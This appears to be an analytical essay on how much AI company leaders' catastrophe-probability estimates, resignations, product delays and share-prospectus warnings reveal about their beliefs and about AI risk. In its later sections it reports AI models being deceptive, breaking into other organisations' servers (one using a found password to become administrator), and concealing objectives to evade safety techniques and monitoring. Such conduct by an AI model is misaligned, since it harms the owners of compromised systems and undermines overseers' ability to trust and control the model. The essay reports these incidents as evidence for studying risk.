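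The agreement could mean that the models' answers reflect a sound assessment of the evidence. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. A phrase copied from the training texts would not obviously rise with capability. But price is only a rough measure of capability, and a more capable model may also reproduce more of the writing of worried specialists.

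The other explanation is that the models repeat a figure from their training texts, and most of the evidence supports it. Eighteen per cent of the written explanations given with the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Longer reasoning widened the stated range of uncertainty but barely changed the estimate. Answers also varied less among the newer models than among the older ones, as one might expect if developers increasingly train on the same material. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements.

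The published median for this question was 5 per cent, so the models can't simply have copied it, but they had plenty of other sources for 10 per cent. A different wording in the same survey produced a median of at least 10 per cent, and Hinton, Musk and many others have given estimates that start at 10 per cent. A model that averages all these texts and is then shaped by further training could easily answer about 10 per cent.

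The models' answers therefore give almost no further evidence about the risk to someone who already knows the surveys. Models trained on those texts would probably answer close to 10 per cent whether advanced AI was very dangerous or fairly safe, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The 241 models also provide fewer than 241 independent opinions, just as three scientists who have compared notes provide fewer than three.

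Kauk suggests testing whether models still answer 10 per cent when their training texts leave out published estimates. That would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask the existing models for odds instead of a percentage, since all 3,330 of his queries cost about $35 in total. If the models then answered "1 in 1,000", their 10 per cent would reflect the percentage scale more than any assessment of the danger.

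## What can be learned from a speaker who gains by being believed?

Unlike a language model, the head of an AI company may gain or lose a great deal by being believed, and most listeners suspect as much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a well-informed speaker can tell a listener whose interests are similar but not identical to the speaker's. It assumes cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no direct penalty for sending any particular message and the listener can't check it. A stated p(doom) comes close to this, since nobody can check whether Amodei believes his figure of 25 per cent.

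### Why an interested speaker ends up being vague

*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the standard example, adapted here to AI danger. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener hears the speaker's message and then chooses a level of precaution. The listener wants precaution to equal the danger and loses the square of any gap between the two. The speaker, perhaps because they sell safety services, wants precaution to be 0.1 higher than the danger and loses the square of any gap from that higher target. Each knows what the other wants.

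Suppose a speaker knows that the danger is 0.4 but wants the listener to take precautions suited to a danger of 0.5. If the listener believed every number, the speaker would say 0.5. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, the speaker would respond by saying 0.6, and the listener would then subtract 0.2. The listener can't reliably work out the exact danger from the speaker's number, because the speaker always has a reason to add more than the listener subtracts. Halving the alarmist's snow forecasts worked only because the alarmist never raised them in response.

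Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the speaker says only "low" or "high" and switches at a cutoff, c. On hearing "low", the listener chooses the middle of the low range, c/2. On hearing "high", the listener chooses the middle of the high range, (1 + c)/2. A speaker exactly at the cutoff must like both results equally, so their target, c + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two:

c + 0.1 = (2c + 1)/4

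This gives c = 0.3. The listener responds to "below 0.3" with precaution of 0.15 and to "above 0.3" with 0.65. A speaker at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. No speaker gains by lying, because anyone below 0.3 prefers 0.15 and anyone above it prefers 0.65. For example, a speaker at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, while a speaker at 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65.

There is no room for a third message. The same condition applies at every cutoff, so each range must be longer than the one below it by 0.4, four times the bias. Two ranges, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7, fill the scale, but three would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the upper of two ranges would have to fill the whole scale, so only one message is possible and the listener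 learns nothing.

So a speaker who knows the danger to three decimal places may say only "high". Even so, the two messages remove about 63 per cent of the listener's average squared error. The vagueness also hurts the speaker, whose average loss would fall from about 0.041 to 0.01 if they could commit to being exact.

If Amodei resembles this speaker, his 25 per cent means only "high". In that case, an interviewer would learn nothing more by asking him for a decimal place, though the question could help with someone who rounds out of habit.

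A speaker who leans towards alarm is more precise when reassuring people, because the "low" message covers less than a third of the scale and the "high" message covers the rest. For a speaker who wants 0.1 too little precaution, the cutoff between the two messages moves to 0.7, so the "high" message becomes the more precise one. A warning from someone who sells AI chips and usually plays down the danger should therefore move listeners more than the same warning from Amodei.

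Unlike this speaker, AI leaders have only an opinion about the danger, however well informed. Their listeners also don't know the size of the bias and don't agree on its direction. Leaders may also be reluctant to lie, because they dislike it or because colleagues who know their real views could expose them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes lying without penalty and fully checkable evidence as two ends of a continuum, and a chief executive talking to a journalist is somewhere in between. Any reluctance to lie makes leaders' words more informative than the model implies, while the uncertainty about bias probably makes them less so.

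Some speakers may want to cause as much alarm as possible, or as little, whatever the truth. They can't convey anything about the overall level of danger, but they may be believable about its parts. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The buyer will take at most one, knows the value of keeping their money, and thinks each good is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer believes it because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. The chance of a sale then rises to two-thirds.

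By the same reasoning, listeners could believe a leader who said that loss of control was a bigger danger than engineered pandemics, even if they ignored the leader's total estimate. They couldn't trust the comparison if the leader's company profited from fear of one danger in particular.

### One number and six audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines what changes when two groups hear the same message. One example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor. Neither group would believe what the firm told it in private. But when the firm speaks publicly, a lie that helps it with one group hurts it with the other, so it may have a reason to be honest.

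Suppose an AI company wants safety researchers to think its technology is dangerous, so that they will join, and wants customers to think it is safe. If the technology really is dangerous, the company gains 3 by convincing the researchers and loses 1 by frightening the customers. If it is safe, the company gains 3 by reassuring the customers and loses 1 by failing to attract the researchers. In private, the company would tell each group what suits it, so neither group would believe it. In public, the company gains a net 2 by telling the truth in either case, so both groups can believe it.

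Now suppose a company loses 4 by frightening customers. A company with dangerous technology would lose by admitting it in public, so its reassurances would be worthless. Farrell and Gibbons call it "subversion" when a speaker could have an honest conversation with one audience in private, but not with a second audience present. Coxon's account of the AI companies sounds like this. He wrote that he hears the executives who soften their wording in the press "express fear privately" (quoted by The Washington Times (2026)).

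A leader's public p(doom) reaches at least six audiences at once.

| Audience | Number that pays | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Unclear | Danger implies power, but it also brings the threat of bans and lawsuits |
| Recruits | Higher, for researchers who care about safety | They want to work where their work matters |
| Staff | Higher, at companies where many already worry | A leader who dismissed the danger would lose their trust |
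| Regulators | Higher for a company that wants strict licensing, lower for one that wants to be left alone | Alarm makes new rules of some kind more likely |
| The public | Lower | Many people already oppose AI and its data centres |
| Rivals | Higher, if the leader wants everyone to slow down | Nobody wants to slow down alone |

A company's position determines which of these incentives matters most. A young laboratory that needs a few hundred brilliant researchers has more reason to sound worried than a firm with a billion customers. As the laboratory grows, its leaders should have more reason to give lower estimates.

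### Speakers who want to look well informed

Leaders may care more about what listeners think of them than about what listeners do. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models an expert whose only aim is to appear knowledgeable. The expert receives a private clue, weak or strong, and makes a forecast. An evaluator later compares the forecast with what happened.

Such an expert has little reason to be honest. If the evaluator took forecasts literally, the expert could usually look better by moving the forecast part of the way towards what everyone already believed. Because the evaluator would realize this, the expert could convey at most whether the true value was higher or lower than people thought, not by how much.

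The model is even less encouraging for a forecast of catastrophe, because nobody will know for years whether today's estimates were good. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the expert conveys no information if the evaluator never observes the outcome.

Experts can also fail to convey information because listeners already lean strongly towards one outcome. In their example with two possible outcomes, no expert can convey anything when listeners already put the probability below a third or above two-thirds, because predicting the likelier outcome is always the best way to look good. Most people start well below a third for AI catastrophe. Experts who know how good they are can still convey something, since only the most confident will risk contradicting the consensus. But their boldness is convincing only because the outcome will expose bluffers, and someone who announces a p(doom) of 90 per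 cent is unlikely to be exposed soon.

People seem to respond to these incentives. In a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (*Looking into Crystal Balls*), participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed that they were honest.

The effect can go the other way when only the winner gets a prize. Ottaviani (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that forecasters in such contests spread their forecasts too widely, because a winner gains little if many others made the same forecast. Competition for press attention is somewhat similar. A commentator who wants to be quoted does better with 1 or 99 per cent than with the usual 10 to 25 per cent, although a chief executive who wants to seem sensible has a reason to stay near that range.

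### The case that alarm pays

Many critics think that AI companies gain from frightening people. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He suggests that an AI able to wipe out civilisation would also seem able to handle work emails. Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, argues that the warnings present the insiders' work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that the warnings win press coverage and impress investors.

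Choosing words about AI with money in mind has a precedent. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. The most direct evidence is a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Landymore (2026) covered it under the title *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

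The commercial shows that Anthropic thought it could evoke this kind of fear and still sell its products. It doesn't show that fear sells AI in general, because a company known for caution has a special reason to remind customers that the technology is dangerous. Similarly, a carmaker known for safety can profit from talking about crashes in a way other carmakers can't.

Serazio's own research counts against the broader claim. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If the threat of extinction were a good way to sell software, one would expect more advertisers to use it.

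Other critics think the companies want favourable rules. If a government believes AI is too dangerous for most people to handle, it might allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it. Yann LeCun, among the best-known advocates of this view, has an interest of his own, since he runs an AI company that would have to comply with any strict rules. Suspicion of this sort appears on both sides of politics. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, presented Coxon's warnings as a pitch for regulation at home and abroad.

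This theory fits some companies better than others. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal for binding safety rules on the largest models. Companies that were exaggerating the danger to get regulated should have welcomed the bill, unless they wanted only rules they had written themselves.

The third accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk all urged a slowdown within a week in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also notes that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety.

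Lennard says her argument doesn't depend on what the executives believe. Talk of extinction could draw attention away from polluted water even if every speaker were sincere. That is a good reason for newspapers to cover both, but not a reason to adjust anyone's p(doom). The accusation would be relevant to the numbers only if leaders were inflating them to distract people. Amodei's earlier views make that less plausible in his case. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), a summary of a conversation that year, reports his opinion that the most valuable safety research is also useful for solving present-day problems.

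Serazio, too, says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Even without that intent, the sales value of fear could bias the figures the public hears by affecting which founders succeed. Suppose half of all founders are worried about AI, and the worried ones find it easier to attract talented researchers and a devoted following. After ten years, the worried founders would run most of the leading laboratories. Even if each gave an honest estimate, the average would be too high.

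### The case that alarm is costly

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played down fears about AI, which suggests that spreading fear is not good for business. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told The New Yorker that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use and has probably gained more from the boom than any other company.

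Zuckerberg apparently thought alarm was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings. He didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

Incentives differ between companies. Nvidia and Amazon have large businesses to protect, while Anthropic began as a small company distinguished mainly by its concern with safety. The silence of very large companies is good evidence that raising alarm doesn't benefit companies of that size. It is weaker evidence about a start-up, though it gets stronger as the start-up grows.

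Investors' reactions are a more direct test. Investors who took the warnings as advertising should have been buying, but AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, as Lennard acknowledges. The fall may have had other causes, and a short fall doesn't rule out a long-term benefit.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three accusations "clearly false". He points out that AI experts with no company to promote are worried too. In Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He evidently thought that working at a large AI company made it harder to warn people.

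The survey shows that company heads didn't invent the worry, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration in their numbers. Amodei's 25 per cent is five times the median answer in Kauk's comparison group of AI researchers from 2023, although it is typical of people who work on AI safety. Opinions within each group vary so much that a comparison like this couldn't detect a modest exaggeration by Amodei.

Some people who reject the conspiracy theory that the warnings are a corporate stunt accept a milder version of it. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the theory was "demonstrably false", but allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He thought their main motive was desperation, because they saw themselves as a few years away from building something that scared them and wanted somebody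 to stop the race.

### What the leaders said before they had companies to promote

An invented fear should appear when it becomes useful. The leaders who now give the best-known figures were mostly worried long before that.

Amodei has the clearest record. In October 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. MIRI, a non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligence, published a summary of a conversation it had held with him and two others about its strategy (MIRI 2014). The 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led a charity evaluator, saying that he often agreed with Amodei and another participant that MIRI's strategy was bad. So Amodei was already a critic of the most alarmed people in the field, but he took the problem seriously enough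 to spend hours discussing it before he had anything to sell.

Amodei was still worried four years later, when he worked at OpenAI. In a July 2017 podcast quoted by Alexander, he hoped that AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave executives a presentation on preventing a "catastrophic" arms race between laboratories. According to The New Yorker, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. Brockman evidently didn't see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise it.

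By 2014, Musk was alarmed enough about AI for Zuckerberg to intervene. This was a year before Musk helped to found OpenAI and nine years before he launched xAI. His later statements are harder to interpret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and he announced xAI that July. His early warnings make it likely that his fear was real, but a pause would also have helped xAI, as a latecomer, to catch up.

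Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent from May 2011 is a borderline case. He had already co-founded DeepMind, but it was a tiny, little-known start-up. He gave the range in a written interview for readers interested in the dangers of AI, who might have included recruits but hardly any customers.

Altman's public tone has changed more than theirs.

| Date | Altman's position | What he said or did |
|---|---|---|
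| Feb 2015 | Not yet at OpenAI, which didn't exist | Wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| June 2015 | Preparing to co-found OpenAI | Said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but there would be great companies in the meantime |
| 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI after the success of ChatGPT | Signed the statement comparing the risk of extinction with nuclear war |
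| Late 2023 | The same | Said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| Sept 2024 | The same | Published an essay on the coming age of AI that named disruption to jobs as the only specific drawback |
| Oct 2025 | The same | Called the chance of doom "big enough to take seriously" |
| Sept 2026 | The same | Joined calls for a slowdown |

Altman and Amodei both behaved as though too much alarm had become a liability. Altman became more reassuring as OpenAI needed more money, at least until late 2024. If fear were mainly a way of raising money, he should have become more frightening. Amodei published a hopeful essay in October 2024, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer".

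Self-interest could still explain Altman's whole record. In 2015 he needed idealistic donors and researchers for a non-profit laboratory, and a threat to humanity would motivate both groups. By 2024 he needed customers and friendly legislators. Alternatively, he may have changed his mind when hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without disaster, then changed it again as AI became much more capable. Both explanations fit the record, as does a mixture of the two. In either case, his 2015 statements are a poor guide to what he believes now, and his calmer statements from 2024 best suited his company.

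Early statements of worry can be evidence that a leader isn't lying, but they can also be evidence that the leader isn't updating on new information. The earlier a person became worried, the less their worry can owe to anything they have seen inside an AI company. In 2013, Amodei had never seen a large language model. If he had already settled on roughly 25 per cent by then, his 2025 number could be sincere and still reflect nothing he had learned since. He doesn't appear to have given a figure in 2013, so nobody can check whether his estimate has changed.

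### Which way each kind of speaker probably leans

Founders of laboratories known for their concern with safety, such as Amodei and his colleagues, have reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk. A high estimate helps them with recruits and worried staff but hurts them with the public and many legislators. They have been concerned for a long time, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely to account for much of their estimates. The bigger distortion is probably in who becomes a founder of such a laboratory, so a listener should treat Amodei's 25 per cent as roughly what he believes, but not as typical of informed people.

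Leaders with a great many customers have a stronger reason to sound calm, and Altman's reassurances from 2023 and 2024 probably understated his worry. His call for a slowdown is harder to discount because it probably won't please customers or investors, though it might suit a company that fears falling behind. Musk's incentives are difficult to judge because he runs an AI company and has attacked others. Listeners have most reason to be wary when he warns about rivals' technology or proposes a delay that would help his own company.

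The heads of Nvidia, Amazon and other large suppliers are almost certainly biased towards low estimates. They may also be sincere, since people who think AI is harmless are more comfortable selling it. But a listener learns little from their reassurances, because they would have offered them in nearly any case. Pichai's remark that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" is more informative, even without a number, because it goes against his commercial interest.

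People outside the companies have interests too. Hinton and Bengio have no product to protect, but campaigners need donations, authors need readers, and commentators who give extreme estimates get more invitations. Their estimates are likely to be biased upwards if they built their reputations on warnings, and downwards if, like LeCun, they built them partly on dismissing warnings.

A leader's refusal to give a number can also be informative. If Hassabis thought the chance was one in a million, he could say so and reassure almost everybody. A leader with a private estimate of 15 per cent has much more reason to say only "above zero". Suppose a listener thinks a silent leader is equally likely to believe 0.1 or 15 per cent, and expects people with the low estimate to withhold it 30 per cent of the time and people with the high estimate to withhold it 75 per cent of the time. Silence is then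 2.5 times as likely from someone with the high estimate, and the listener's best guess at the leader's estimate rises from about 7.5 to nearly 11 per cent. The effect would be smaller for someone like Ibrahim, who said she would only be guessing, because a person who distrusts such numbers would keep quiet whatever they believed.

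## Do the leaders' actions and legal disclosures support their numbers?

A leader can easily say "25 per cent" without believing it. Resigning, delaying a product or letting inspectors in requires some sacrifice, so these acts can be better evidence of belief than a number. But the sacrifice has to be greater, all things considered, for someone who doesn't hold the belief than for someone who does. The economist Michael Spence made the same point about education in 1973, arguing that even a degree that teaches nothing useful can show an employer that a worker is able, as long as less able workers find degrees harder to get.

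Suppose a researcher who resigns from an AI company with a public warning would lose shares worth $500,000 but gain publicity that she values at $200,000. If she thinks her work is bringing a catastrophe closer, stopping that work is worth another $800,000 to her, so resigning leaves her $500,000 better off. If she doesn't think so, resigning leaves her $300,000 worse off, and she stays. But if the shares were worth $100,000, she would resign even if she weren't worried, and if they were worth $2 million, she would stay even if she were. We can infer her belief from her choice only if the shares are worth between $200,000 and $1 million.

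### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He told Axios that he had left after four months, and employees' shares start to vest only after six, so his first would have vested in about November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 per cent of their holdings that day. Someone who thought the danger was hype would have had a strong reason to stay another ten weeks.

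Coxon's post accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer. He still owns OpenAI shares, so he might have gained from damaging Anthropic alone, but a general scare about AI would have cost him money. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he believes his warning, but not that he discovered something alarming inside Anthropic.

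A researcher's resignation with a public warning can be strong evidence that the researcher fears a catastrophe but much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose that in a given year 1 in 100 researchers who fear a catastrophe resign with a public warning, compared with 1 in 2,000 of those who don't fear one. Such a resignation then multiplies the odds that the researcher fears a catastrophe by 20. Now suppose that 40 per cent of researchers would fear a catastrophe if advanced AI were very dangerous, and 20 per cent if it were fairly safe. The chance that a particular researcher resigns with a warning is then 0.43 per cent in the dangerous case and 0.24 per cent in the safe one, so the resignation multiplies the odds that AI is very dangerous rather than fairly safe by only about 1.8.

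Even that ratio is too high for a listener who would have heard about any researcher who resigned. Among 1,000 researchers, the chance of at least one such resignation is 99 per cent in the dangerous case and 91 per cent in the safe one, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. Listeners would learn more from the number of resignations than from the most dramatic one.

Staying at a company is also hard to interpret. The Next Web reported that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger kept working at Anthropic.

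### What the companies gave up

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

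OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned from the model that autumn and gave its rivals more time. But a leader who thought extinction was impossible might have made the same decision, because customers don't want software that deceives them, just as they don't want a car with unreliable brakes. OpenAI had also had to admit in July that its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The episode shows that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release, which a listener might reasonably have doubted, but it is weak evidence about whether Sam Altman's private figure is 2 per cent or 20.

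Anthropic has faced more serious consequences, though over a different question. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. The dispute was still in the courts when *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a continuing threat to Anthropic's sales.

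A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in, so the refusal passes Spence's test. It reveals a belief that governments might misuse AI. Dario Amodei may count some kinds of misuse among the ways things could go "really, really badly", but a person could refuse the Pentagon and still think that AI will never escape human control.

### Calls to slow down and the measured pace

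On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman wrote the same weekend that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though he said pacing didn't mean stopping. Neither man committed himself to much. It would be almost impossible to show that Altman had failed to meet his standard, because nobody can observe how fast development could otherwise have been.

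In November METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. It confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research.

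The timing doesn't settle whether this is hypocrisy, though it looks like it. Anthropic supplied the data between mid-August and late October, and most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so the finding can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

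On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei compared recent progress to building a car that can do 200 miles an hour when people had been driving at 60. He said Anthropic had decided to drive at perhaps 90 and spend the time working out how to do so safely (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Ninety is 50% faster than 60, and the doubling that METR measured would correspond to 120. On this account, restraint means speeding up by less than the company could.

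A promise to pause alone would be strong evidence that a company takes the danger seriously, because a company that doubted the danger would have little reason to give up sales. A call for everyone to pause together is much weaker evidence, since the company gives up nothing unless its rivals agree. Anthropic has moved from promising to pause alone towards calling for a joint pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company should strengthen safeguards or slow development. Early in 2026 Anthropic removed what the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* calls a core safety commitment. The Center says the company dropped its promises to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

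In June, Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", an industry-wide proposal described in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. After reading the company's share prospectus closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He expects it to accept outside evaluators but to make the rest depend on other companies.

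Anthropic's decision to invite METR in is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than his essay is, because it exposed the company to risk. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data", and the resulting report, which was awkward for the company, came out two weeks before its shares began trading. A company that was only posing as concerned about safety would have had more to fear from such a visit. Anthropic limited the risk by keeping the right to redact the report, and the redactions stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates.

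### The prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic's came out on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

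In the best-known sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability, and neither Ortutay nor Mills reports one anywhere else in the filing. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that people who call the sentence a confession skip its conditions. Because it states only that some people are worried about what could happen if safeguards fail, someone could sign it whether their p(doom) was one in a million or 90 per cent.

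Securities law gives companies a strong reason to include such sentences. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and they can recover up to the shares' offering price. Companies face no comparable penalty for including an unnecessary warning.

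Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Suppose including the warning put off investors and reduced that sum by 0.01 per cent, or about $8 million, while omitting it could lead to a lawsuit for the full amount. The lawyers should then include the warning if they see more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing such a lawsuit. The lawsuit would have to follow a lesser disaster, because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. The company would therefore include the same warning whether its leaders put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent.

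Hubinger's post had made it even riskier for Anthropic to leave the danger out of its filing. The State of AI, a website about the industry, noted before the filing that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, one of its current team leaders would be on record contradicting it. To the extent that Anthropic included the warning because of posts like Hubinger's, the warning adds no evidence beyond those posts.

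The law doesn't fully explain the wording of Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, sold shares under the same rules in June 2026 with 38 pages of risk factors, yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, close to Amodei's 25. The two prospectuses differ far more than the two men's estimates, which suggests that the wording depends at least as much on lawyers, branding and employees' public statements as on the chief executive's beliefs.

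Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus is too calm in tone. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and always in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

The more informative passages describe things that have already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan reports that the company also admitted its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing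 their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result.

Regulators and courts can check claims like these, and US courts have let investors sue companies that described an event as hypothetical after it had occurred. The incidents are evidence about the danger itself, whatever number Amodei has in mind. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) also quotes the company's warning that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".

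Investors read all this and bought the shares anyway, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. This doesn't show that they thought the risk of extinction was small. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. The same is true of a $100 note, so an investor who cares only about money should be willing to swap one for the other at any p(doom). Only disasters that ruin Anthropic but leave the investor alive should lower the price.

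### A low risk in July and a 25 per cent chance overall

The prospectus is about what AI might do in the future. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic also assessed the models it already has, and concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in them was low. At first sight, this conflicts with its chief executive's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

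The two statements are about different risks. Amodei's figure covers every future AI system that anyone builds, and seems to include misuse as well as misalignment. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent in the first year and doubles every year. Anthropic could truthfully call the first year's risk low, yet the total over eight years would be 23 per cent, with nearly half in the eighth year.

How much a low risk today should reassure anyone about the future depends on why it is low. In October, METR's best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that Anthropic was right about the present risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Good training might also keep the risk low in the next models, but limited capability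 gives no such reassurance, especially since METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before.

METR also criticised the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Chan and Huamani add that METR compared the public and private versions and found that the public one understated how fast development was accelerating.

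Despite these faults, the company's "low" rests on better-stated evidence than Amodei's 25 per cent. The report names the systems, the type of harm and the date, and it gives reasons that METR could examine and reject. METR has ties to the industry, since AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, but it accepts no payment from them and was willing to embarrass the company. Nobody could write a comparable review of Amodei's figure, because he has published no argument for 25 as opposed to 5 or 50. However, "low" is vague, since it could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

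### If they believed it, would they stop?

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the Center's more specific charges, including that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

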